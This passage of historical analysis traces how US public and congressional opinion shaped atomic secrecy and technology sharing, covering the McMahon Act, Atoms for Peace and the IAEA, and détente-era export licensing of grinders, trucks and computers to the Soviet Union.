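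Only a quarter of Eberhart's respondents admitted they were worried about the bomb, and many said they left it to the government. But their main complaint about American foreign policy was that the government was "giving in" too much to other countries, and they widely distrusted the Soviet Union. A president could therefore expect trouble from voters if he seemed to be giving the bomb away, but little pressure if he kept it.

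### Truman's retreat

Before the debate began, Truman announced in a radio address on 9 August 1945 that the United States and Britain would not reveal the secret of the bomb until they had found a way to control it. If he had then shared anything that opponents could call the secret, they could have accused him of breaking his word as well as making a concession.

Truman had told Stimson that he agreed with taking Russia into American confidence. In a message to Congress on 3 October, he called for international arrangements to renounce the use and development of the bomb, but he proposed to begin talks with Britain and Canada and did not mention talks with the Soviet Union. Five days later, at an impromptu press conference, he said that the United States would not share the engineering and technical details with anyone. TASS, the Soviet news agency, reported the refusal from New York on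 9 October, so Soviet officials heard of it about as soon as American voters did. In a speech on 27 October, Truman called American possession of the bomb "a sacred trust".

It is hard to say how much of this retreat was due to public opinion. At the September cabinet meeting, Truman had already ruled out giving away industrial knowledge, so his October refusal was less of a reversal than it appeared. He did give up the direct approach to Moscow, but Byrnes had his own reasons for opposing that. According to State Department notes of a meeting on 10 October, Byrnes said he had begged Stimson not to recommend a discussion of international consultation in the president's message. Byrnes thought the government knew too little about atomic energy and the future world situation.

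At the 23 October meeting, Byrnes insisted that any cooperation depended on free inspection at all times. He noted that the United States could not even get information about conditions in Romania and Bulgaria. The polls made it easier for Byrnes to prevail, but he might have prevailed without them.

In early November Byrnes asked Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, for a policy paper. Bush suggested three stages. Countries would first open their research laboratories to foreign scientists. If that went well, they would exchange practical information about industrial uses and set up an inspection system. In the last stage, they would all agree to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. Bush wanted the Soviet Union to join in proposing the scheme, but the United Nations would run the negotiations. Stimson had warned against negotiating through a large conference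 because he thought Moscow would not take it seriously. Byrnes liked the UN route partly because it avoided direct talks with the Soviets.

Truman, the British prime minister Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister William Mackenzie King adopted most of Bush's plan in a declaration on 15 November. They called for a UN commission to propose a plan, in separate stages, for exchanging information, preventing cheating and eliminating atomic weapons. Each stage would depend on the success of the one before, so Truman could answer the charge at home that he was giving something for nothing.

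In December, however, Byrnes went to Moscow to win Soviet support for the commission, and senators feared that he would hand over scientific information before any inspection system existed. Some of the most influential belonged to the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy, which had begun hearings on 27 November. They included Tom Connally, the Democratic chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, and Arthur Vandenberg, the leading Republican on foreign policy. The senators complained to Byrnes before he left and then to Truman, who had Acheson relay their concerns to Moscow. Byrnes secured Soviet agreement to the commission, but Truman had to reassure Vandenberg again that safeguards would come before disclosure.

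Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a veteran financier, to present the American plan to the UN commission in June 1946, probably partly because of his standing in Congress. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would control uranium and all dangerous atomic work, and no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and rejected international inspection. By September Baruch saw no prospect of agreement.

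### From exchange to control

Congress had meanwhile been writing its own rules, beginning with proposals for who would run the atomic programme after the war. The Evening Post's *Use of Atomic Energy* (1945) reported that Brien McMahon, a first-term Democratic senator from Connecticut, had introduced a bill in early September to put atomic energy under federal control and ban private exploitation. The army preferred the May–Johnson bill, which military lawyers had drafted with help from Bush and another senior scientist, James Conant.

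*Liminal 1946* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes how the army's May–Johnson bill lost support. Many scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, resented army control and lobbied effectively. By the end of 1945 Truman had stopped supporting the bill, and McMahon had offered a replacement close to what the scientists wanted, with a civilian commission and much less secrecy. McMahon's bill allowed some exchange of scientific information with other countries, and its section on information was titled "Dissemination of Information".

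The bill was still before McMahon's committee when a spy scandal became public. Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected in September 1945 with evidence of a Soviet spy network in Canada. Truman, Attlee and King knew about it when they met in November. The American public learned of it only in February 1946, when General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, leaked the case to the press. Wellerstein writes that Groves was not very worried by the spy ring, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered important. The leak was useful to him because it badly damaged the campaign against secrecy.

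One of the spies was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked for the project in Montreal. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, his case hurt other scientists because he justified himself by appealing to social responsibility, in words much like those of the law-abiding scientists who were campaigning for international control. Senators who had admired the scientists now had reason to question their judgement.

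The title of the bill's information section became "Control of Information". In April the committee gave the armed forces an official role through a Military Liaison Committee and created a new legal category called restricted data. This category covered all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing the uranium or plutonium that fuels them, or using those materials to generate power, except what the new Atomic Energy Commission judged safe to publish. It therefore included a great deal of civilian technology. Another clause banned exchanges with other nations about industrial uses until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards were in place, so a president would need the agreement of both houses before sharing even power-plant technology.

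The Senate passed the bill by voice vote on 1 June. The House added a requirement that the FBI investigate everyone with access to restricted data and raised the maximum penalty for espionage to death, then approved its version on 20 July by 265 votes to 79. The final text kept both changes, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, on 1 August 1946.

According to Wellerstein, the bill's main opponents in Congress had thought it too lax on security, and the April changes satisfied most of them. People who wanted more openness argued mostly in print, in places such as the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Few legislators still agreed with them by the time the bill came to the floor, so neither vote was a contest between openness and secrecy.

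### How the Act shut out Britain and Canada

British scientists had done much of the early work on the bomb. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to pool their countries' efforts and set up a Combined Policy Committee, on which Canada also had a seat. They promised to get each other's consent before using the bomb against anyone or giving information to third parties. In 1944 the two leaders agreed privately at Hyde Park to continue full collaboration after the war. Brown notes that Roosevelt never told any member of his government about this agreement.

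The McMahon Act made no exception for allies. Once it was in force, the commission could not share restricted data with Britain any more than with the Soviet Union. The Quebec Agreement was still secret when Congress voted on the Act, and its drafters had not seen the agreement. McMahon reportedly said later that he would have written the law differently if he had known about it.

Officials had practical reasons for withholding information from Congress. At a later cabinet meeting, according to the Truman Library, Patterson complained that a congressional committee had leaked practically all of his secret atomic testimony. The cabinet generally agreed that committees should not know all the facts about the bomb. Secrecy may have protected some military information, but it also meant that legislators wrote a law on sharing without knowing what the United States had already promised to share.

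The administration was backing away from Britain before the Act passed. In November 1945 Truman had signed a memorandum with Attlee and King that promised "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. By the following spring the three governments could not agree on what the phrase meant. In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, Acheson (1946) reported that Attlee had urged King to take a strong position and that King had declined. The Canadian embassy wrote only that Canada had given the Americans full information about its own work, which Acheson saw as a way to avoid interpreting the agreement. Truman soon abandoned the November terms, which Bush, Groves and Byrnes all opposed.

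Britain began contingency planning for its own plutonium in September 1945. The McMahon Act gave Britain, a close American ally, another reason to develop the weapon independently. In January 1947, with the Americans no longer sharing and no agreement in sight at the United Nations, a small group of ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb. Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, told them that the country could not accept an American monopoly.

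### How Britain regained access

The restrictions eased in steps over twelve years.

| Year | Change | What Britain could receive |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | Modus vivendi, a working arrangement between the US, British and Canadian governments | Technical information in limited areas |
| 1951 | Amendment to the McMahon Act | Some data on processing uranium and on reactors, but nothing on weapon design |
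| 1954 | New Atomic Energy Act, which also set rules for civilian exports | Some data on the size, power and effects of weapons, for joint defence planning |
| 1958 | Further amendment and the US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement | Weapon designs and nuclear materials |

The administration had to tell Congress's new Joint Committee on Atomic Energy about two awkward wartime promises to Britain. The United States needed British consent to use the bomb, and Britain was receiving half the uranium shipped from the Congo while the American programme was short of it. The Americans got most of what they wanted in the modus vivendi of January 1948. Britain gave up its right of consent and let the United States have more of the uranium. In return it received technical information, which the administration defended as serving the "common defense and security", a phrase from the Act.

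The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, just under four years after Stimson's memorandum and at the start of the period he had predicted. Britain now asked for complete collaboration, including on weapons. In February 1950, however, the authorities exposed Klaus Fuchs, a senior physicist in the British atomic programme, as a Soviet spy. He had been at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, during the war. Acheson, by then Secretary of State, later wrote that the talks went into "a deep freezer" and stayed there for the rest of his time in office.

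Bruno Pontecorvo, another physicist from the British programme, fled to the Soviet Union in October 1950. Donald Maclean, who had handled atomic matters at the British embassy in Washington, defected in 1951. Both defections strengthened the position of those in Congress who thought that secrets shared with Britain would reach Moscow. Their concern had some basis, since Fuchs's information did help the Soviet Union build its first bomb. But he had passed it on during the years of cooperation, before the McMahon Act existed.

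Churchill, back in office, went to Washington in January 1952 hoping to shame the Americans into sharing, but came home with nothing tangible. Britain tested its own bomb that October. President Dwight Eisenhower thought the restrictions on allies unreasonable, but the 1954 Act brought Britain few practical benefits. Brown blames this partly on Lewis Strauss, Eisenhower's adviser on atomic affairs, who was consistently less willing to share than the president.

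In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Americans felt vulnerable to Soviet missiles. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, wrote to Eisenhower to suggest pooling their efforts against the Russians. Strauss came to support the idea while passing through London, and Eisenhower soon promised close scientific collaboration. Congress amended the law the following summer.

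The 1958 amendment limited the sharing of weapon designs to allies that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons, which in practice meant Britain. That condition made the exchange much easier to defend. Britain had already tested a hydrogen bomb, so it knew much of what critics might accuse the president of giving away, and it had technical knowledge to offer in return. By then, American leaders could also present cooperation with Britain as a way to catch up with Moscow.

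### Was the Act a backlash?

Truman shared no atomic technology with Moscow, so any backlash would have been against the prospect of sharing it, and it took the form of a law, the McMahon Act, rather than lost votes. But the Act's strictness could also be explained in at least two other ways.

McMahon said Congress cut off Britain because it did not know about the wartime deal. Ignorance may well explain why nobody wrote an exception for allies into the bill, but it cannot explain why the ban lasted so long. If it were the main cause, legislators should have restored British access when they learned of the deal in 1947. Instead, many were alarmed that Britain had a say over the use of American bombs, and the administration then persuaded London to give up that right. Wider access took another decade. The American officials who opposed full cooperation in 1946 already knew about the Quebec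 Agreement, so ignorance does not explain their opposition.

The struggle over civilian or military control explains more of the act's strict secrecy. McMahon's side wanted a civilian commission, and many critics of that plan cared most about security. McMahon won over most of them, along with the War Department, by accepting controls on "restricted data" and a formal role for the armed forces. On this reading, strict secrecy was a concession made to secure civilian control, and the ban on sharing with other countries was a side effect of that domestic bargain.

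The concession was acceptable, however, only because hardly anyone in Congress wanted to defend sharing. The members questioned in September 1945 overwhelmingly opposed it, five months before the spy case became public and well before the April bargain. The House also added the death penalty and the FBI investigations after the War Department had already got what it wanted, so a deal with the army cannot explain them.

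## Atoms for Peace, 1953–1957

In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that the nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, supply other countries with material for civilian atomic work. The McMahon Act's ban on sharing industrial uses of atomic energy was still largely in force, but Congress rewrote the law the following summer. In 1957, the Senate agreed that the United States should join a nuclear agency with communist members.

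### From Operation Candor to the United Nations

The proposal grew out of an attempt to tell Americans how dangerous the arms race had become. As NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021) recounts, Truman appointed a disarmament panel in 1952, chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The panel reported in January 1953 that each superpower might soon be able to destroy the other in a surprise attack, and it urged the next president to speak more openly about this.

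Eisenhower ordered a series of speeches under the code name Operation Candor. C.D. Jackson, a magazine publisher who had become his adviser on psychological warfare, ran the project. Jackson and others found most of the drafts too grim, and Eisenhower never delivered them. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb about twenty times as powerful as its first, which made a frank speech that offered no hope even harder to give.

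Eisenhower then thought of a common fund of nuclear material. Hall's *The Agency Loses Its Initiator* quotes a memoir in which Eisenhower recalled telling his assistant Robert Cutler about the idea in September. Cutler wrote at once to Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, asking him to consider what would happen if both superpowers gave the United Nations "X kilograms" of fissile material, the fuel of both bombs and reactors. Strauss replied on 17 September that the idea deserved study, but that too little was known about Soviet stocks to make an agreement practical, according to a summary of Strauss (1953), *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities*.

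Strauss worked on the idea anyway. He and Jackson met so often over breakfast that the project got a new code name, "Wheaties". Strauss suggested storing the uranium diluted in liquid, so that a thief would have to steal an enormous volume to make one bomb. The discussions also produced the plan for a new international agency. Eisenhower took the draft to a summit in Bermuda, where Churchill and his advisers objected to two phrases that sounded belligerent. Eisenhower changed both and was still revising the draft on the flight to New York.

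### What the speech stressed

On 8 December 1953 Eisenhower told the General Assembly that the Soviet Union now shared the secret of the bomb. He could therefore propose cooperation without seeming to give that secret away, as Stimson had seemed to do in 1945. He described the American arsenal and the damage a surprise attack would do, then what atomic energy might do for farming, medicine and above all electricity in "the power-starved areas of the world". He proposed that the governments principally involved contribute uranium and fissile material to an international atomic energy agency, which would allocate it for peaceful uses.

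*Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" Speech* (1953) presents the lack of strict worldwide inspection as an advantage, because governments could begin without first settling their suspicions of each other. Eisenhower also said he expected Congress to approve such a plan, although American law forbade much of it. He did not mention that power reactors produce plutonium, which can be used in bombs. NuclearPolicy101 argues that he and Strauss had considered thieves raiding the bank but not governments diverting plutonium from their own reactors.

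The American press almost unanimously praised the speech, and much of it treated the offer of cooperation as a blow struck in the Cold War. By February 1954 administration officials had drafted a plan to promote the proposal at home and abroad, as the Eisenhower Foundation's *Operations Coordinating Board Develops a Strategy to Promote Eisenhower’s Atoms for Peace* (1954) describes.

### Why the bank was supposed to cost Moscow more

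The bank also had a military purpose. In 1950 American planners had estimated that the Soviet Union would need 200 atomic bombs to destroy the hundred largest American cities, since only about half would reach their targets. Oppenheimer's panel later put the number between 600 and 15,000. Under either estimate, using up Soviet fissile material would delay the point at which the Soviet Union had enough bombs.

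An invented example shows how the bank could do this. Suppose the Soviet Union has enough material for 100 bombs and makes enough for 50 more each year, while the United States makes enough for 300 a year. If neither country contributes, the Soviet Union will have enough for 200 bombs in two years. If each contributes enough for 40 bombs a year, Soviet stocks will grow by only 10 bombs' worth a year and take ten years to reach 200, while American stocks will still grow by 260 a year. The same contribution would take up 80 per cent of new Soviet production but only about 13 per cent of American production.

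Strauss thought the bank would not delay the danger for long once Soviet scientists had mastered hydrogen bombs, which need much less fissile material for the same explosive power. Soviet diplomats also understood the American advantage. When the United States later proposed that both countries stop producing fissile material, the Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin asked why the Soviet Union should agree when the Americans had been producing it for five years longer, according to the National Security Archive's *We can't go on the way we are*.

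The stockpile argument was more useful with legislators than in the speech itself. The speech mentioned the American lead in numbers and said the plan would begin to shrink the world's stockpiles, but it did not say that the Soviet Union would lose proportionally more. Saying so would have given Moscow an obvious reason to refuse. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told Congress in 1956 that the main attraction of the programme and the proposed production halt was that they would keep the Soviet Union from amassing enough material for a devastating attack.

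The plan to draw down both the American and Soviet stockpiles remained mostly a hope, because Moscow never accepted it. When the International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, the United States offered 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the fissile form of uranium, and the Soviet Union offered 50. The United States could easily spare the material, but the Soviet contribution was too small for anyone to claim that the agency's uranium bank was draining Soviet stocks.

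### The Atomic Energy Act of 1954

Eisenhower asked Congress to amend the law in February 1954 and signed a new Atomic Energy Act on 30 August. The two leading Republicans on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, Representative Sterling Cole and Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, sponsored it. The Act kept the secret category of restricted data but let the Atomic Energy Commission share some of it with other governments, including data on uranium refining, reactors, fissile material production and industrial uses. The commission could also supply reactor fuel, but it could not share weapon designs.

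Each country first needed an "agreement for cooperation" under section 123 of the Act, reached in four steps.

1. The other government promised to protect whatever it received, not to pass it on without permission, and not to use the material for weapons, weapons research or any other military purpose.
2. The president approved the agreement and stated in writing that it would promote American defence and security and not put them at unreasonable risk.
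3. The agreement went to the Joint Committee and waited there for thirty days while Congress was in session.
4. It could then take effect, unless Congress had passed a law to stop it.

The third and fourth steps reversed the 1946 rule. Industrial exchanges could now begin unless Congress voted to prevent them, so congressional inaction no longer blocked them.

Congress accepted the change partly because the Joint Committee would oversee the agreements. The committee had nine members from each house and could write atomic legislation itself, and the commission was legally required to keep it fully informed. An administration that satisfied these eighteen members seldom had to persuade the rest of Congress. But the safeguards rested largely on promises. The Act did not require inspections, although American negotiators wrote some inspection rights into the agreements.

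The fiercest dispute over the bill was about a largely domestic question, whether private companies or public bodies should control atomic power. Democrats held up the Senate over it for much of July 1954. Without this dispute, the international provisions might have attracted more criticism.

Agreements followed quickly. Time's *The Atom Keeping a Pledge* reported that the government was preparing to supply material and information to Britain, Canada, Belgium, Italy and others. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Research Reactors for Foreign Application*, the National Security Council specified that fuel for small research reactors should not be of weapons quality. None of these agreements was with the Soviet Union or its allies.

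The Act allowed the president to join an international pool only through a treaty or with the approval of Congress. The shared bank, the part of the plan that involved Moscow, therefore faced a much stricter requirement than a section 123 agreement did.

### The Senate fight over the agency

In October 1956, eighty-two countries met in New York to settle the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). All of them supported the final text. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957) called this a remarkable result for a subject so close to national security. In March 1957, Eisenhower sent the statute to the Senate, where it needed a two-thirds majority.

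The opposition came largely from the president's own party. Time reported that conservative "Old Guard" Republicans expected a giant "giveaway" of atomic secrets and feared that communist China would join and benefit. On 2 May Strauss went through the objections with Eisenhower. The table is based on Goodpaster's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957).

| Objection | Answer |
|---|---|
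| The treaty is a "give away" | It is not |
| More countries will be able to build atomic weapons | They will anyway, and the treaty provides for inspection |
| Communist China can join | The United States can withdraw, and China would have to accept inspection |
| Existing agreements with single countries are enough | They do not cover every friendly country, and many countries have no inspection |
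| Soviet satellite states could obtain American material | The United States can direct its material to countries with which it has its own agreements |
| Members could later change the treaty against American interests | A change needs a two-thirds vote, and the United States could refuse it or leave |

The answer about satellite states was strong, but it made the common bank much more like the existing American programme, with Washington choosing who received its uranium. The answer about China, which Eisenhower added himself, claimed too much, because the agency inspected projects it assisted and a member that asked for no help could avoid inspection. Nobody at the meeting seems to have used the argument that the bank would be a greater burden on Moscow.

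The next day, Eisenhower spent forty minutes with Hickenlooper and William Knowland, the Republican leader in the Senate. Hickenlooper had sponsored the 1954 Act, but Eisenhower still had to win him over, which shows how differently senators regarded an agency with communist members. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957) contains four days of hearings held that month with the Joint Committee.

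The Senate gave its consent on 18 June, on the condition that the United States would leave the agency if members adopted an amendment the Senate had rejected. Congress also limited the material the commission could give the agency to 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, small quantities of other materials, and enough to match what other members supplied. Any more would need a new law. Eisenhower completed ratification on 29 July, and Cole became the agency's first director general.

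### Why Congress accepted it

Eisenhower's framing clearly helped. Voters who had wanted to keep "the secret" in 1945 were now hearing about hospitals and power stations, and the Soviet bomb had made the question of secrecy seem out of date. But opponents still called the agency a giveaway in 1957, after more than three years of publicity.

Eisenhower's reputation fits the experimental finding that voters trust a concession more when a hawk makes it. He had commanded the Allied armies in Europe, and few people could believe he was careless about defence. But he still had to work hard to persuade senators in his own party. His standing may have reassured voters more than it reassured politicians who thought they understood the subject as well as he did.

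Commercial interest gave the programme allies that Stimson's plan had lacked. The 1954 Act let private American companies own reactors, and the companies hoped to sell reactors abroad. Morehead Patterson, for a time the chief American negotiator on the international agency, was president of American Machine & Foundry, which built research reactors. In the summer of 1957, according to Time, the government more than doubled the uranium-235 available for lease or sale at home and abroad, to 100,000 kilograms. Commercial interest explains support for the agreements with friendly countries better than it explains support for the agency, which might have competed with American suppliers.

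The best explanation is that the adversary received very little. Comparing the agreements with the agency makes this fairly clear, because both involved the same president, slogan and industry. Agreements with friendly governments passed with little trouble, while the agency, which communist states could join, provoked a serious fight. Senators accepted it after hearing that American material need not reach those states. The comparison is imperfect because the agency required a treaty, which also attracts more attention than an agreement that sits before a committee for thirty days. Still, the objections focused on communist access, as one would expect if that mattered most.

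The Soviet Union also had less to gain than in 1945. It already had the bomb, and in June 1954 it opened a small nuclear power station. It did receive the information that Western scientists presented at a 1955 conference in Geneva, but so did everyone else, and Soviet scientists presented work there too.

### The backlash after India's test

In March 1954 Soviet officials asked how the United States could expect to limit the spread of nuclear weapons by spreading reactors that made plutonium. American officials studied the question and considered putting fuel production under international control. In the talks on the agency's statute, the American negotiator James Wadsworth proposed that countries receiving its help with power reactors hand over their used fuel, which contains plutonium. India, the Soviet Union and several developing countries objected, and Washington told Wadsworth to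 give way.

NuclearPolicy101, which is highly critical of the programme, gives several reasons for this retreat: Eisenhower did not want to endanger the new agency, he thought economical nuclear power was at least a decade away, and his government worried far more about a larger Soviet arsenal than about new nuclear states. Congress also had some warning, as hearings in 1957 and 1958 established that up to 10 per cent of nuclear fuel production could go unaccounted for even under strict inspection.

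On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s and that used American heavy water, a liquid that helps sustain the reaction. India had promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, but the agreements did not explicitly rule out a "peaceful" explosion. Of the objections Strauss answered in 1957, the one about new nuclear states proved the best founded. Communist China, which had drawn much louder warnings, built its bomb with early Soviet help and did not join the International Atomic Energy Agency until 1984.

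Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Jimmy Carter signed in March 1978. To buy American reactors or fuel, countries without nuclear weapons now had to accept international inspection of all their nuclear facilities, not just those that used American supplies. New agreements under section 123 had to give the United States a say over reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used fuel. A country that tested a nuclear device would normally lose its American supplies. The year before, Congress had abolished the Joint Committee, which had protected the programme for two decades.

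The backlash came more than twenty years after Eisenhower's speech. He had died in 1969, and Carter faced it instead. When Carter approved fuel for India's Tarapur power station in 1980, under an agreement signed in 1963, the House voted to block the shipment and the Senate let it go ahead by two votes.

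## Technology sales to the Soviet Union, 1972–1987

President Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, wanted more trade with the Soviet Union as part of détente, their policy of easing tension with Moscow. Soviet leaders needed Western grain, machinery and loans. Kissinger hoped to use that need to win their cooperation on arms control and the Vietnam War, an approach he called linkage. The Congressional Research Service (1973) noted that Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev linked diplomacy with economics at the Moscow summit of May 1972.

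Officials also expected trade to bring economic gains. In *Henry Ford and the Kama River Project*, Johnston (1971) sent Kissinger a draft memorandum by Peter Peterson, Nixon's adviser on international economic policy. Peterson predicted that trade would create jobs and improve the annual balance of payments by about $500 million by 1975. The Defense Department accepted that estimate even though it opposed looser rules.

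American companies sold the Soviet Union machine tools, computers, oil-exploration equipment and complete chemical plants, but they were minor suppliers. Gustafson (1981), in *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, put American high-technology exports to the Soviet Union in 1979 at 183 million dollars, about a tenth of what West Germany, France and Japan together sold. All four countries belonged to COCOM, a committee of Western allies that agreed on what not to sell to communist states. An American exporter of embargoed goods needed COCOM's consent as well as a licence from the Commerce Department.

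Officials worried about a backlash well before the summit. Early in Nixon's presidency, an American company applied to sell gear-cutting machines to three Soviet vehicle factories. The officials who reviewed the application, including the one from the Defense Department, supported it. But Congress was about to hold hearings on export controls, and the officials feared the public and congressional reaction, partly because critics could challenge their evidence. They passed the decision to Nixon, who refused three times before approving 311 machines in May 1971, according to *Details of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983), a review by GAO, Congress's auditing agency.

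Schultz recommended looking for this kind of evidence, although it shows the officials' fears and not Nixon's. When Nixon first refused the licences, he cited the general state of relations with Moscow. Some of his officials later wanted to exchange them for Soviet help with American prisoners in North Vietnam, but the Soviet government publicly rejected such bargains. GAO found no record of why Nixon finally agreed.

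### The Bryant grinding machines

Bryant Chucking Grinder, a Vermont company, made machines that ground the parts of miniature ball bearings very precisely. A missile's guidance system relies on gyroscopes, spinning wheels that register changes in direction, and flaws in their bearings can send a warhead off course. In 1961, after a Senate subcommittee attacked a planned sale of such machines to the Soviet Union, the Commerce Department revoked the licences.

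The company sought licences again in 1972. Shortly before Nixon left for Moscow, the interagency committee that reviewed licences unanimously advised the White House to refuse. The recommendation was not adopted, and after the summit the administration reopened the case on the grounds that the Soviets could buy equivalent machines elsewhere. Commerce sent a technician to a Swiss bearing factory, where he watched American and Swiss grinders working side by side and concluded that they were comparable. Defense then withdrew its objection without asking whether the Swiss might agree not to sell. The committee reversed itself with little discussion, and Commerce issued the licences after referring the case to the White House.

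GAO pointed out that this reasoning contradicted Nixon's stated policy that foreign competition did not justify an export that would contribute significantly to Soviet military hardware. All the reviewing officials knew that the grinders could, and probably would, ease Soviet military shortages of precision bearings.

Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative activist, went much further in *Exporting U.S. Technology*, writing that the Soviets had imported 164 of the grinders and that the bearings they produced were essential to the guidance of long-range missiles. Some critics also said the machines had given the Soviet Union MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reported this only as an allegation. Gustafson wrote that the sale "may have been" one that suddenly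 filled a gap in Soviet missile technology, but he thought it almost impossible for any single export to produce a sudden military advantage, because a major weapon depends on so many technologies.

The timing also counts against the claim about MIRVs. The Soviet Union began flight-testing them in 1973, only a year after the licences, so its engineers had presumably settled the basic guidance design before they could have made much use of the grinders. The machines may well have helped Soviet factories produce more good bearings. That would still have been a military benefit, but a smaller one than critics described, and the Soviet Union could probably have gained much of it by buying from Switzerland.

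### The Kama River trucks

In the early 1970s the Soviet Union was planning the world's largest truck factory, on the Kama River east of Moscow. Henry Ford II considered a major role for his company but withdrew in 1970 after remarks by Defense Secretary Melvin Laird suggested he opposed helping the Soviets build trucks. At the time, North Vietnam was using Soviet trucks in its war against American forces.

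A year later, Peterson suggested to Nixon that "domestic political considerations" might have changed now that so many American troops had left Vietnam. He offered to telephone Ford himself, or Nixon or Kissinger could do it. He estimated that the project could be worth $200 million to American firms, and the Soviets intended to build the plant with or without them.

Nixon approved the first licences in November 1971, and this time the Defense Department did not object. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Kissinger reminded the Commerce Secretary that later applications for the project should still go to the White House. In 1972 these included applications for computer-controlled milling machines under the COCOM embargo. Officials were not sure that Nixon's support for the factory extended to embargoed tools, so they recommended approval and alerted the White House to the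 problem.

The last major item was a large computer, which the government licensed in mid-1975, around the time of the joint Apollo–Soyuz spaceflight. A task force led by the Defense Department drew up ten safeguards to stop the Soviets from using it for weapons research. The manufacturer refused to let its employees collect data on how the Soviets used the machine, fearing that Moscow would accuse them of espionage. As a compromise, a representative of the factory would send monthly reports to the American embassy, and the company would countersign them. GAO could not confirm that the final licence contained all the safeguards, because Commerce had lost the document. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that anyone did more than spot-check the reports, which arrived as thick computer printouts.

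The safeguards were meant to protect the computer's spare capacity and technology, and did nothing to keep the Kama River plant's trucks from the Soviet army. In 1979 Lawrence Brady, a Commerce Department official, told a House committee that the army was receiving the trucks. The Office of Technology Assessment reported the same year that the Soviets had altered equipment at the plant to make military vehicles. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, American officials reported that the invading forces had Kama River trucks.

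The critics were therefore right about where some of the trucks would go. But an American refusal might not have kept the trucks out of Afghanistan, since the French company Renault was already negotiating for the main role in the project and other countries could supply similar computers. Still, this case was much easier to make to voters than the one about ball bearings, because anyone could understand a truck carrying soldiers without having to estimate the accuracy of a missile.

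### What Congress did about trade with Moscow

Congress passed four main measures between 1974 and 1979. The first and last dealt with technology, and the middle two used trade mainly for other purposes.

| Measure | What it did | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Defence procurement law, August 1974 | Let the Secretary of Defense review exports to communist countries and recommend refusal; a president who overruled him had to inform Congress | Protecting military technology |
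| Jackson–Vanik amendment, January 1975 | Denied normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration | Freedom to emigrate |
| Stevenson amendment, January 1975 | Limited new Export-Import Bank credits for the Soviet Union to 300 million dollars over four years, with tighter limits on energy projects | Control of public lending and influence over Soviet policy |
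| Export Administration Act, September 1979 | Told the Defense Department to list the most critical military technologies, and licensing officials to consider foreign competition | Protecting technology without losing exports |

The Jackson–Vanik amendment attracted far more public attention than the licensing rules. In August 1972 the Soviet government began charging educated emigrants, most of them Jews, a heavy exit tax. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat known for being tough on Moscow, and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment to Nixon's trade bill. It united anti-communists, labour unions, Jewish organisations and liberals concerned about human rights, a much broader coalition than technology sales alone were likely to attract. The Senate adopted it 88 to 0.

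Kissinger had preferred to raise emigration privately. The Soviet government rejected the trade agreement it had signed in 1972, and Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 people in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. Emigration then rose to about 51,000 in 1979, so the law's effect is hard to judge.

Although Jackson–Vanik did not ban any technology sales, it and the credit cap probably reduced them more than the stricter licensing did, because the Soviet Union was short of foreign currency. The Office of Technology Assessment found that all Soviet orders for complete American factories came during the brief period when the Export-Import Bank was lending to Moscow. In 1977, West Germany and France supplied about $7 billion in official export credits to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, compared with $945 million from the United States. Some American firms worked around the lack of American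 credit by selling through foreign subsidiaries, so the Soviets still received American technology while other countries got the equipment orders.

The 1979 Act drew on the work of a Defense Department panel under Fred Bucy, president of the electronics company Texas Instruments. In 1976 the panel argued that the government should worry less about finished products and more about design and manufacturing know-how, especially where the seller trained the buyer. A turnkey factory, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run, was among the riskiest transfers by this standard.

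Deciding which technologies were critical proved difficult. The first public list, in October 1980, was so broad that Gustafson thought the whole Commerce Department would be too small to administer it. He also argued that the Soviet economic system obstructed the spread of imported technology far more than any embargo could. He made an exception for priority fields such as weapons, where Soviet engineers were already skilled enough to learn from the imports.

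Nixon did not stay in office long enough to face most of the criticism. His successor, Gerald Ford, stopped using the word "détente" in 1976 while Ronald Reagan was challenging him for the Republican nomination. Reagan complained mainly about arms control and Soviet behaviour, and much less about the machine tools. The most unpopular sale of the period was of subsidised American grain rather than strategic technology. The Soviets bought huge quantities in 1972, and many Americans blamed the deal for higher food prices.

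### Carter's refusals and the Dresser plant

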